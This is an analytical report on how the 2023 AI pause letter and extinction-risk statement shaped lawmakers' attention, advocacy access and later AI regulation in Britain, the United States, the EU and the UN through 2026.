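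The clearest sign of a change at the White House comes from its press briefings. On 30 March, the day after the pause letter reached the news, a Fox News reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning in Time that everyone on Earth would die if AI development did not stop. People in the room laughed, and she remarked on the reporter's delivery before describing the administration's existing work on AI. Two months later, when reporters asked her about the extinction statement, she answered soberly that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the country had to reduce its risks to seize its opportunities.

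However, the first question concerned one writer, Yudkowsky, who had made the most extreme prediction available, while the second concerned a statement signed by Turing laureates and the heads of companies Harris had just met. Jean-Pierre's second answer repeated a line the administration had been using for weeks. She neither endorsed nor dismissed the claim about extinction. Rishi Sunak, who repeated CAIS's comparison the same week, went further.

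Over the following months the White House negotiated the voluntary commitments that seven companies made in July, and then prepared the executive order of 30 October. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

### Brussels answers the pause letter

European legislators responded to the pause letter more directly than anyone in Washington did. They were drafting the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, when FLI published the letter. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act, including its lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, replied with their own open letter.

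They shared some of FLI's concerns but thought some of its statements alarmist. They agreed with what they took to be its core message, that the rapid progress of powerful AI needed serious political attention. They did not endorse a pause. They promised to add rules for very powerful AI to the Act, and asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit on controlling it.

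This is the best-documented link between either text and a group of lawmakers, because the twelve members of the European Parliament said that FLI's letter prompted them to write. They accepted its urgency, dropped its request for a pause and attached the rest to work already under way. Parliament had been discussing rules for general-purpose models before March, and FLI's own policy staff had lobbied for them, so the idea did not originate with the letter. The letter probably made the rules easier to defend. The members also requested a summit seven weeks before Sunak announced his. There is no sign that he took the idea from them, but by April it was already circulating among people who had read the pause letter.

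European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in full in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts, and presented it as a reason not to underestimate very real threats. Sunak quoted it at the Royal Society six weeks later and offered more reassurance than she had.

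Her proposals, though, had little to do with extinction. She urged Parliament and the member states to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had drafted more than two years earlier mainly to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in hiring or policing. She also suggested an international panel of scientists modelled on the one that assesses climate change, and offered European start-ups time on the Union's supercomputers. A signatory could have supported the panel, but the computing time was meant to help European companies build more AI. Like Sunak, she used the sentence to add weight to the passage without letting it constrain what she said next.

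### The United Nations

António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations (UN), took up the warning within two weeks. On 12 June, at the launch of a paper on online disinformation and hate speech, he told reporters that the alarm bells over generative AI were deafening, and loudest from the developers who had designed it. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world had to take them seriously.

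He named neither CAIS nor its statement, but the date and the comparison leave little doubt that he was referring to it. Like some of the headlines, he equated the dangers themselves, which suggests that he or his speechwriter learned of the warning through the press. On the same occasion he looked favourably on the idea of a UN agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. CAIS had not proposed such an agency, but OpenAI had published a similar suggestion in May.

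The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July, chaired by the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly. Guterres told the members that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, but he again cited no text. Much of his speech dealt with subjects the Council already knew, such as cyberattacks, terrorism, disinformation and autonomous weapons. He wanted states to ban weapons of this last kind by 2026 if they worked without human control.

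Two specialists briefed the Council. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies and needed their own means of testing it. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the extinction statement, warned that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. Russia's representative doubted that the Council should be discussing the subject. Zeng's appearance mattered because a Chinese scientist was making an argument that many diplomats would otherwise have taken for a preoccupation of Californian companies.

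That October, Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI that included Zeng and Jaan Tallinn, the FLI board member who had signed both texts. Most of the other members had taken no part in either campaign.

### The list of names as a credential, 2025 and 2026

The most sustained use of the extinction statement came long after it had left the news. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain that seeks a worldwide ban on superintelligence, briefs politicians one at a time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes more than 70 meetings she held with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third were in the House of Commons, about a third in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Between 80 and 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar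 with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks.

She says that if she opens with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, politicians ask how, and she has to prove an extraordinary claim as a stranger from a pressure group. They start reading if she instead begins with the 2023 statement and shows them the list of signatories. Some remark on Bill Gates's name. Others are surprised, even uneasy, that people who build the technology signed, and she tells them that she felt the same and began to wonder what was worrying those developers. By then the politicians want an explanation, and she can explain how developers train AI systems.

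García Martínez reports that parliamentarians sometimes object that company heads exaggerate the power of their products to attract investment. She calls this a fair concern, but replies that Hinton and Bengio gave the same warning and that some employees of AI companies were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to speak freely. Because CAIS recruited both scientists and executives, its statement is harder to dismiss as company promotion or as a belief held only by academics.

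The list of signatories has also become more distinguished since CAIS published it. García Martínez attributes the warning to Nobel Prize winners, among others, but Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis did not win their prizes until 2024.

One in three of the lawmakers she met went on to support ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges an extinction risk and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. People had told the group at the start that no politician would sign anything so strongly worded. By 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, about three full-time advisers had collected 125 signatures from politicians in several parties in sixteen months and had prompted two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment in the Commons. The evaluation recommends that donors give ControlAI more money, so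 it is not neutral, but the signatures and debates are on the public record. It is unclear how much of this the extinction statement achieved, because ControlAI's advisers also brought opinion polls and newspaper articles, followed up relentlessly and, most importantly, asked each politician for something specific. The politicians who agreed to a 45-minute meeting were also presumably more open-minded than those who did not.

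ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. ControlAI (2026) reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. Connor Leahy, who attended the Bletchley summit, leads its American work. The group's description of itself says that Nobel laureates, leading experts and company heads have warned of extinction from superintelligence. Some of them have done so elsewhere, but the 2023 extinction statement refers only to "AI".

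Independent volunteers now also use the statement in Congress. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) provides papers for meetings with congressional offices. The four-page handout *AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026) quotes the statement in full on its first page, with a selection from what Torres gives as more than 695 signatories. It does not mention the pause letter. *Meeting Cheat Sheet* (Torres, 2026), a one-page guide for the advocate's own use, contains a timetable for a 30-minute conversation. It sets aside five minutes, straight after the introductions, for the question of who is concerned, and Torres advises advocates to show the list and "let the names land" during that time.

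Torres's materials also use signatures to support more than the signatories agreed to. He asks Congress to prohibit superintelligence until scientists have proved it safe, and supports this with the names of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose companies he describes as racing to build it. He suggests answering the objection that experts disagree by saying that they differ on how large the danger is and how soon it will come, but not on whether it exists, and he gives 10 per cent as the lowest estimate. The extinction statement contains no figure, so its signatories did not have to accept one. A well-informed staffer who noticed this would have reason to doubt the rest of the handout.

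It is not known how many offices have received these papers or what they thought of them. By 2025 CAIP had held 406 congressional meetings, and its staff saw most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and the Senate about once a quarter. Green-Lowe still found it "humbling and startling" how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks, or had never heard the case made calmly and simply. CAIS had wanted to make it common knowledge that experts were worried. It seems to have succeeded among people who followed the subject, but in Congress, where staff change jobs often and have little time to read, advocates had to start again in each new office.

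The statement was also less useful in discussions of a particular proposal. Green-Lowe reports that one of the most common questions in CAIP's meetings was what some other group thought of CAIP's policy, because most offices want to support a bill only if it has a good chance of passing. The answer depended on the positions of companies, professional bodies and other advocates, and the statement showed only that its signatories had agreed on a priority in 2023.

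## How much of the access the statements can explain

A senator or minister who met a specialist in extreme AI risk in 2023 may have done so because of the two statements. They could equally have done so because they had tried ChatGPT, heard a warning from a chief executive, or employed an adviser who already knew the specialist. Such private contacts leave few records, so the evidence for each explanation comes mainly from dates, funding and what the people involved later said.

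### New products and old contacts

ChatGPT and GPT-4 best explain why governments suddenly wanted advice on AI. Many of the congressional staffers whom Akash Wasil met in May and June asked him what a large language model was, a question more likely prompted by the chatbots than by the extinction statement. Industry lobbyists found Congress just as welcoming. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, thought members of Congress wanted to be educated and said he was "pushing on an open door", according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

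Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, took a similar view of Britain. He told Politico in September 2023 that think tanks like his had petitioned the government for years about pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Ministers now seemed more receptive, but he was not sure the lobbying had improved. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. Lobbyists seldom play down their own success, which makes his account more credible, but Politico was investigating his movement's influence, so he had a reason to make it look small. The two statements and the chatbots were both part of the changed world he described, so his remark doesn't show how much each mattered.

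The products also don't fully explain why officials took up extinction. A politician alarmed by ChatGPT could have worried about jobs, copyright or disinformation instead, as Senator Richard Blumenthal mostly did at his first hearing in May.

Company heads may explain some of the access. Before the extinction statement appeared, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had met Vice-President Harris and had joined Demis Hassabis at Downing Street. They could raise extreme risks in those meetings without an open letter. When they signed the CAIS statement, it benefited from access they already had.

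### The London network

Politico's London investigation offered another explanation. It reported that effective altruists, whose movement began at Oxford, had helped push existential risk up the government's agenda through donors, think tanks and sympathetic advisers.

Part of its evidence was that three of the four partner organisations the Frontier AI Taskforce had just announced had backing from donors linked to the movement. Open Philanthropy had paid for much of CAIS's work. ARC Evals' parent organisation had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from a fund Jaan Tallinn had set up. The Collective Intelligence Project had started with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed.

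The personal ties are more revealing because they show how a specialist could reach officials without publicity. David Krueger, who had suggested the one-sentence statement, supervised the doctorate of Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had worked in the technology department since April. Krueger therefore already had a student in the government when he joined the taskforce's research effort. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which former civil servants had founded in 2020, presented a paper at 10 Downing Street on regulating frontier models, and the prime minister's special advisers on AI attended. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was arranging to spend one day a week on secondment to the department before the summit.

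Matt Clifford, an adviser to the taskforce and Sunak's representative in preparing the summit, encouraged such moves. In June he told an effective altruism conference in London that anyone who cared about AI safety should explore joining or being seconded to the government, because each side knew so little about the other.

The British government disputed the movement's influence on its policy and said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience said it was independent and non-partisan, and worked on both near-term and distant risks. Whittlestone shared the worry that AI companies would dominate discussions of regulation, and said she had pressed for more independent experts at the summit. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the leading laboratories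 existed.

Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at Belfield's centre who did not identify with the movement, supported part of Politico's account. He saw a definite push to place people from existential-risk organisations directly into policymaking posts, and had told colleagues he had reservations about it. His evidence carries more weight than outside critics' because he worked alongside the people he described.

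### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

Politico's second investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had in effect created the institute in 2022 with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

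Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in two grants, in 2019 and 2021. In April and May 2023 it gave RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government, $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity. By 19 April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, said he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. The pause letter had been in the news for three weeks by then, and CAIS published its statement six weeks later. Alstott therefore started earlier than Wasil and reached nearly as many staffers, without a public campaign.

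The organisations rejected the suggestion that donors were directing policy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or send them to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing them. However, in a document updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity. RAND said its rules stopped funders from influencing its findings, and that Alstott had asked for his plan to stay off the public internet only because it was unfinished. CSET said its research was completely independent. Senator Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions, while Senator Young's said its fellow specialised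 in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.

A network like this one can influence policy long before the public notices. Documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought his former colleague Ben Buchanan into the White House while working there himself between March 2021 and June 2022. Buchanan helped write the administration's AI policy and became one of the main designers of its limits on exporting advanced chips to China. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

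Matheny later became head of RAND, which helped the White House with the executive order of October 2023. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who opposed the order, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts. He also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in writing the order. Cruz's letter is partisan and also accuses RAND of helping to censor Americans. The recommendations could also overlap with the order because RAND and the White House were drawing on the same ideas. Even so, draft clauses are useful to an official who has to produce an executive order, and neither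 FLI's statement nor CAIS's contained any.

Donor-funded networks explain who was available to advise better than they explain the timing. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to effective altruism, said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico report, that groups like Open Philanthropy had begun building their policy network nearly ten years earlier, when AI risk "wasn't on anyone's radar". If the network alone had been enough, existential risk should have reached the top of the agenda well before 2023. More plausibly, years of grants had produced trained people, and ChatGPT led policymakers to seek their advice.

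The network and the extinction statement were also not wholly separate causes, since Open Philanthropy was a major funder of CAIS. Open Philanthropy's grants reached so much of AI safety research that most specialists a government might hire would have had some connection with it. A grant can therefore show how someone became qualified for a post, but not where their opinions came from.

### Testing the claim for each government

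Three tests help separate the effect of the statements from these other causes. Any change the statements caused must have come after them. Officials responding to them would probably have cited them at some point. And if the statements helped people gain access to government, at least some of those people should have lacked it before.

The extinction statement explains only part of the access in Britain. The taskforce's £100 million, Rajkumar's appointment and the Downing Street meeting all came before it, and the decision to hold a summit probably did too. The pause letter preceded all of these, but there is no sign that ministers had it in mind. Sunak did respond to the extinction statement within days and quoted it in October, and Ian Hogarth used it to recruit specialists when he became head of the taskforce. CAIS's partnership with the taskforce is the best example of new access. Krueger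 is a weaker example because he already had a student in the department. The statement made an existing policy easier to explain and probably helped CAIS, but the new products, the company heads and a few advisers account for most of the change.

In the United States, the statements' effect on Congress has to be judged separately from their effect on the White House. At a hearing in May, Senator Blumenthal read out an old remark by Altman about a threat to humanity's existence, but suggested that it might refer to jobs. At another in July, he raised extinction himself, as a danger that many people besides the witnesses had mentioned. His Horizon fellow might also have influenced him, but the influence of a fellow who worked for him throughout would not explain why he changed between the two hearings. Senators also heard from new people. In December, Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the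 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered their questions at one of Schumer's forums. MIRI is a Californian organisation, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that had spent two decades on the theory of how to control superhuman AI. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024), a hostile commentary, reports that Schumer asked those present for their "P(Doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI would wipe out humanity. The statements had helped to make such concerns respectable, which probably contributed to invitations like Bourgon's, though Yudkowsky's essay in Time had also made MIRI's views famous.

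Wasil's meetings are weaker evidence of new access, because he was already getting them by cold email before CAIS published anything. Schumer was still undecided in October. He said that some people at a forum had been very worried and others had not, but that with a danger so severe "we can't take the risk." So the extinction statement made a modest difference to what members of Congress would discuss.

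There is much less sign that the statements affected the White House. Company heads could already get meetings there, Buchanan had been working on AI policy since at least mid-2022, and RAND had specialists who could help with drafting. The press secretary discussed the extinction statement only when reporters asked about it. Existing contacts explain the administration's actions well enough without the letter or the statement.

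The pause letter does best on the first two tests in the European Union. Twelve members of the European Parliament responded to it by name within a month and promised rules for very powerful AI. But FLI gained little new access there, because its staff had been lobbying on the AI Act for some time. Ursula von der Leyen's later use of the extinction statement shows that it had reached her speechwriters, but not that it got anyone a meeting. The same is broadly true of the United Nations, where António Guterres took up the comparison with nuclear war within two weeks.

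If FLI and CAIS had published nothing, most of these governments would probably still have met the laboratories, hired specialists and looked for advice on advanced models. Extinction would have come up later and less often, and small organisations such as CAIS would have found it harder to gain access to governments.

### Whether public pressure helps insiders

Public pressure can help people inside institutions even if it does not get them their posts. A civil servant who worries about losing control of AI can point to Turing laureates who have said the same in public. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who disliked the trend, told Politico that such arguments had been "very much on the fringes of credible discussion" six months earlier. An adviser who proposes safety tests may also seem moderate if FLI is asking for a halt to training. Sociologists call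 this a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative when the public thinks less of the moderates because it associates them with the radicals.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both ideas in online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the second experiment, about climate change, participants read about a fictional group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The researchers separately varied the group's methods. Some participants read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, others that its members damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate group.

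Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 among people who had read about the violent methods and 69.3 among the rest. This was a small effect, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers varied). An earlier experiment on animal rights found an effect of about the same size. But a radical demand had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Extreme demands and extreme methods each reduced support for the radical groups themselves.

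These results offer little support for the idea that the pause letter made milder proposals look reasonable to the public. The letter's demand was radical, but its method, collecting signatures, was tamer than the marches in the experiment's moderate version. The effect might work differently on officials. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the general public pays more attention to actions than to aims, because a group can word its aims to make a good impression. Legislators, whose job includes comparing proposals, may care more about the aims. The twelve European legislators called parts of the letter alarmist and then presented their own rules as the sensible response, much as a contrast effect would predict. But they were already working on such rules, so their response is weak evidence of the effect.

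Simpson and colleagues also admit that their design favoured a contrast, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. A later preprint on climate protest, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit to moderates. Protests that blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests reduced it further. Moderates may be able to protect themselves by openly rejecting radicals. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, moderate climate activists gained public support when they actively distanced themselves from radicals. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, by contrast, advises radical and moderate groups to emphasise the grievances they share. All this research concerns climate or animal rights, on which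 most people already had opinions. Far fewer had settled views on AI in 2023, and nobody can say with confidence whether radicals would help or harm moderates on that issue.

Simpson and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents could persuade the public that radicals and moderates were really one group. Much of the criticism in Washington presented them that way. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* listed reporting rules, licences for AI firms and a complete pause together as policies that effective altruists and their allies were pursuing, and it introduced the movement with Yudkowsky's view that stopping a malign AI could be worth the risk of nuclear war. A congressional fellow who wanted only better testing could expect critics to hold that view against them too. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher who works on the safety of technical systems, had stopped calling his field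 "AI safety" because "it's a tainted word now."

### What strategists chose next

Some campaigners concluded that an open letter was not enough. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in spring 2023 to build a lasting movement for a halt, and its members soon began holding street protests. Most were peaceful and small, so by the standards of the experiments, PauseAI combined a radical demand with moderate methods.

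MIRI changed direction more sharply, announcing in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders had come to believe that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that only an international halt could prevent a catastrophe. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bourgon's place at Schumer's forum suggests that an organisation could keep its access despite extreme public views, at least while senators were curious.

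People who worked closer to government were more cautious. At the London conference, Clifford warned that playing up apocalyptic risks was not usually effective with policymakers. A prominent figure had told Wasil not to go to Congress. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes an anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington, unsympathetic to the movement, who thought that "scary hyperbole" could impress a policymaker for two meetings, but that the subject would then fade unless the visitor proposed something the policymaker could do.

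The way Ted Lieu's interest developed supports this researcher's view. In November 2023, six months after Lieu signed the extinction statement, FLI showed congressional staff and members a short film about AI and nuclear war. Emilia Javorsky of FLI pressed him there to restrict the release of open-source models, but he would not commit. By the time *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* appeared, he was co-chair of the House task force on AI and said that being scared of frontier models was not enough to legislate on, and that he needed to know what harm Congress was trying to stop.

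CAIS moved towards conventional lobbying. Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reports that CAIS and the Center for AI Policy both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and that each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of the year. Varun Krovi, who ran government relations for CAIS's lobbying arm, told ABC News that educating members and their staff built trust because he was not asking them to support or oppose a bill. Fellowships take a similar approach over a longer period. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends the programme to donors, states that every fellow who had finished it had stayed in policy or public service. The fellows presumably wanted such careers anyway, but they will still be in government long after a news story has passed.

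ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told Politico in 2023, while he worked at the AI company Conjecture, that effective altruists' closeness to the laboratories had made them "very subservient to the AI companies". His group therefore campaigned publicly for politicians to support binding rules, but lobbied them in private, one meeting at a time. Its 125 British signatures average two to three a month for each adviser, which is slow compared with an open letter that can gather a thousand names before it is published. But every signatory was a legislator, and an adviser had usually spent most of an hour answering their questions first.

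## What the statements asked for and what followed

A legislator's signature constrains an AI company only if it leads to a law that the company has to obey. FLI's letter named particular measures, so readers can compare them with what laboratories and governments did afterwards. The table shows where six of the letter's demands stood at the start of December 2026.

| Demand in the pause letter | Nearest measure adopted | Date | Did it bind anyone? | Status now |
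|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months by all leading laboratories | Separate stops by OpenAI and Anthropic | September and November 2026 | No, each company decided for itself | OpenAI resumed after 11 days; Anthropic's delay has just begun |
| A government moratorium if the laboratories did not act | European Commission's power to take a model off the EU market | August 2026 | Yes, companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, but it does not cover training | In force |
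| Audit by outside experts | EU duty to test models that pose a "systemic risk" | August 2025 | Yes, though companies may run the tests themselves | In force |
| Tracking of computing power | US duty to report very large training runs and computing clusters | October 2023 | Yes, companies in the United States | Revoked in January 2025; a narrower EU duty to report large models remains |
| Liability for harm from AI | EU product liability rules extended to software | Late 2024 | Yes, once member states apply them | Deadline for member states is 9 December 2026 |
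| Public money for safety research | Britain's £100 million taskforce, now the AI Security Institute | April 2023 | No, it was spending and not a rule | Still testing models |

The extinction statement is harder to assess, because CAIS asked only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority. One rough test is to compare how governments handle AI with how they handle the two other dangers the statement named, pandemics and nuclear war. International inspectors visit nuclear sites under treaty, and World Health Organization member states adopted an agreement on pandemics in May 2025. No treaty deals with extinction from AI, and no international body has the right to inspect an AI laboratory.

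### No pause in 2023

None of the leading laboratories announced a pause. Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI would not start training GPT-5 within six months. This may have come close to what FLI asked, but only because OpenAI's own schedule allowed it. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismissed the letter as "virtue signalling" with no real effect. He had an interest in the matter as an early backer of OpenAI and a co-founder of Inflection AI.

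The evidence is clearer for Google, which told developers in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and reported in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. At least one laboratory was therefore probably training a model more powerful than GPT-4 during the months of FLI's proposed pause. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had registered an AI company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date. He launched it as xAI in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November.

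In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy promising to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic itself judged whether that condition was met. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* takes its title from this change.

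Spending also grew sharply. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

On the letter's first anniversary, FLI's Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He applauded Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, but wrote that the most powerful systems were "still largely ungoverned". Companies faced little or no legal liability when people misused their systems, for example to make deepfake pornography.

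Aguirre's view of the laboratories, or at least FLI's public position, had also changed. In 2023 FLI believed that the laboratories would welcome a pause if they all stopped together. A year later Aguirre thought they had shown "beyond all doubt" that they cared most about speed and competitive advantage, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety on them. His evidence does not quite settle this, because the laboratories never received a credible offer to stop together. Their refusal to stop alone was to be expected under FLI's original theory.

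### Washington's promises and its reporting rule

Aguirre hoped for regulation partly because of what the Biden administration had done in 2023. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would let inside and outside experts test new models before release, protect model weights from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated material. FLI had also asked for outside scrutiny and watermarks. But the companies' promises covered only models more powerful than those already available, and the government could not punish a company for breaking them.

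The executive order of 30 October had more force. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to set reporting requirements. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to notify the government and share its safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them as well.

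An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. FLI wanted to halt every run larger than GPT-4's, while Biden asked for reports on runs about five times the size of GPT-4's, without halting any.

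The Future of Life Institute had suggested in its FAQ seven months earlier that computation be counted, and *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023) set out the institute's wider programme on 12 April. Researchers had discussed tracking computing power for years, and the people who helped the White House with the order had worked on the idea independently, so the rule did not necessarily come from the institute.

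President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had been in force for less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024 but had not completed them, so the US requirement to report large training runs ended with the order.

### Brussels and the states

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has lasted longer. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose a systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. These developers must notify the European Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce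 the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its powers to fine companies and take models off the market began in August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

The EU AI Act is the binding measure most closely connected with the letter. It contains the rules for very powerful AI that twelve members of the European Parliament had promised in their reply to FLI, though Parliament was discussing such rules before the letter. But the Act does not require developers to prove before training that a system will be safe. Outside testing is also weaker than FLI wanted. A code of practice from July 2025 asks companies to use independent evaluators in many cases, but signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

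Liability rules made less progress. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI sue for damages. The EU's revised product liability rules now count software as a product, so someone injured by a faulty AI system can claim against its maker, but this falls well short of a special liability regime for the most capable models.

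CAIS had a more direct part in California, where its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo annual outside audits. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them if their models caused severe harm. It came closer to FLI's programme than any other bill that reached an American governor. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

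Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which left out the audits in the earlier bill. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

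Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls SB 53 "relatively light touch" and notes that it came almost three years after ChatGPT. It expresses doubt that governments moving at this pace could write binding rules within a year if they suddenly needed to. CAIS deserves some credit for putting the subject before California's legislature, since SB 53 grew out of the fight over the vetoed bill, but Newsom rejected the measures that would have constrained companies most.

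### The reversal of 2025

By the time SB 53 passed, the leaders of two governments that had taken up AI safety in 2023 were describing AI mainly as an opportunity. On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, although it contained much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley text.

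Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change suited ministers' interest in growth, but it hurt researchers who studied discrimination more than it hurt specialists in extreme risks. Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) describes the institute as the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. That access still depended on Anthropic's consent.

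David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in August 2025 that "doomer" predictions had proved wrong, because no laboratory had pulled far ahead of its rivals. In October he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to govern. He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state legislation. The heads of the leading laboratories had gained some credibility by signing the CAIS sentence in 2023, but Sacks held a company's warnings about its own product against it.

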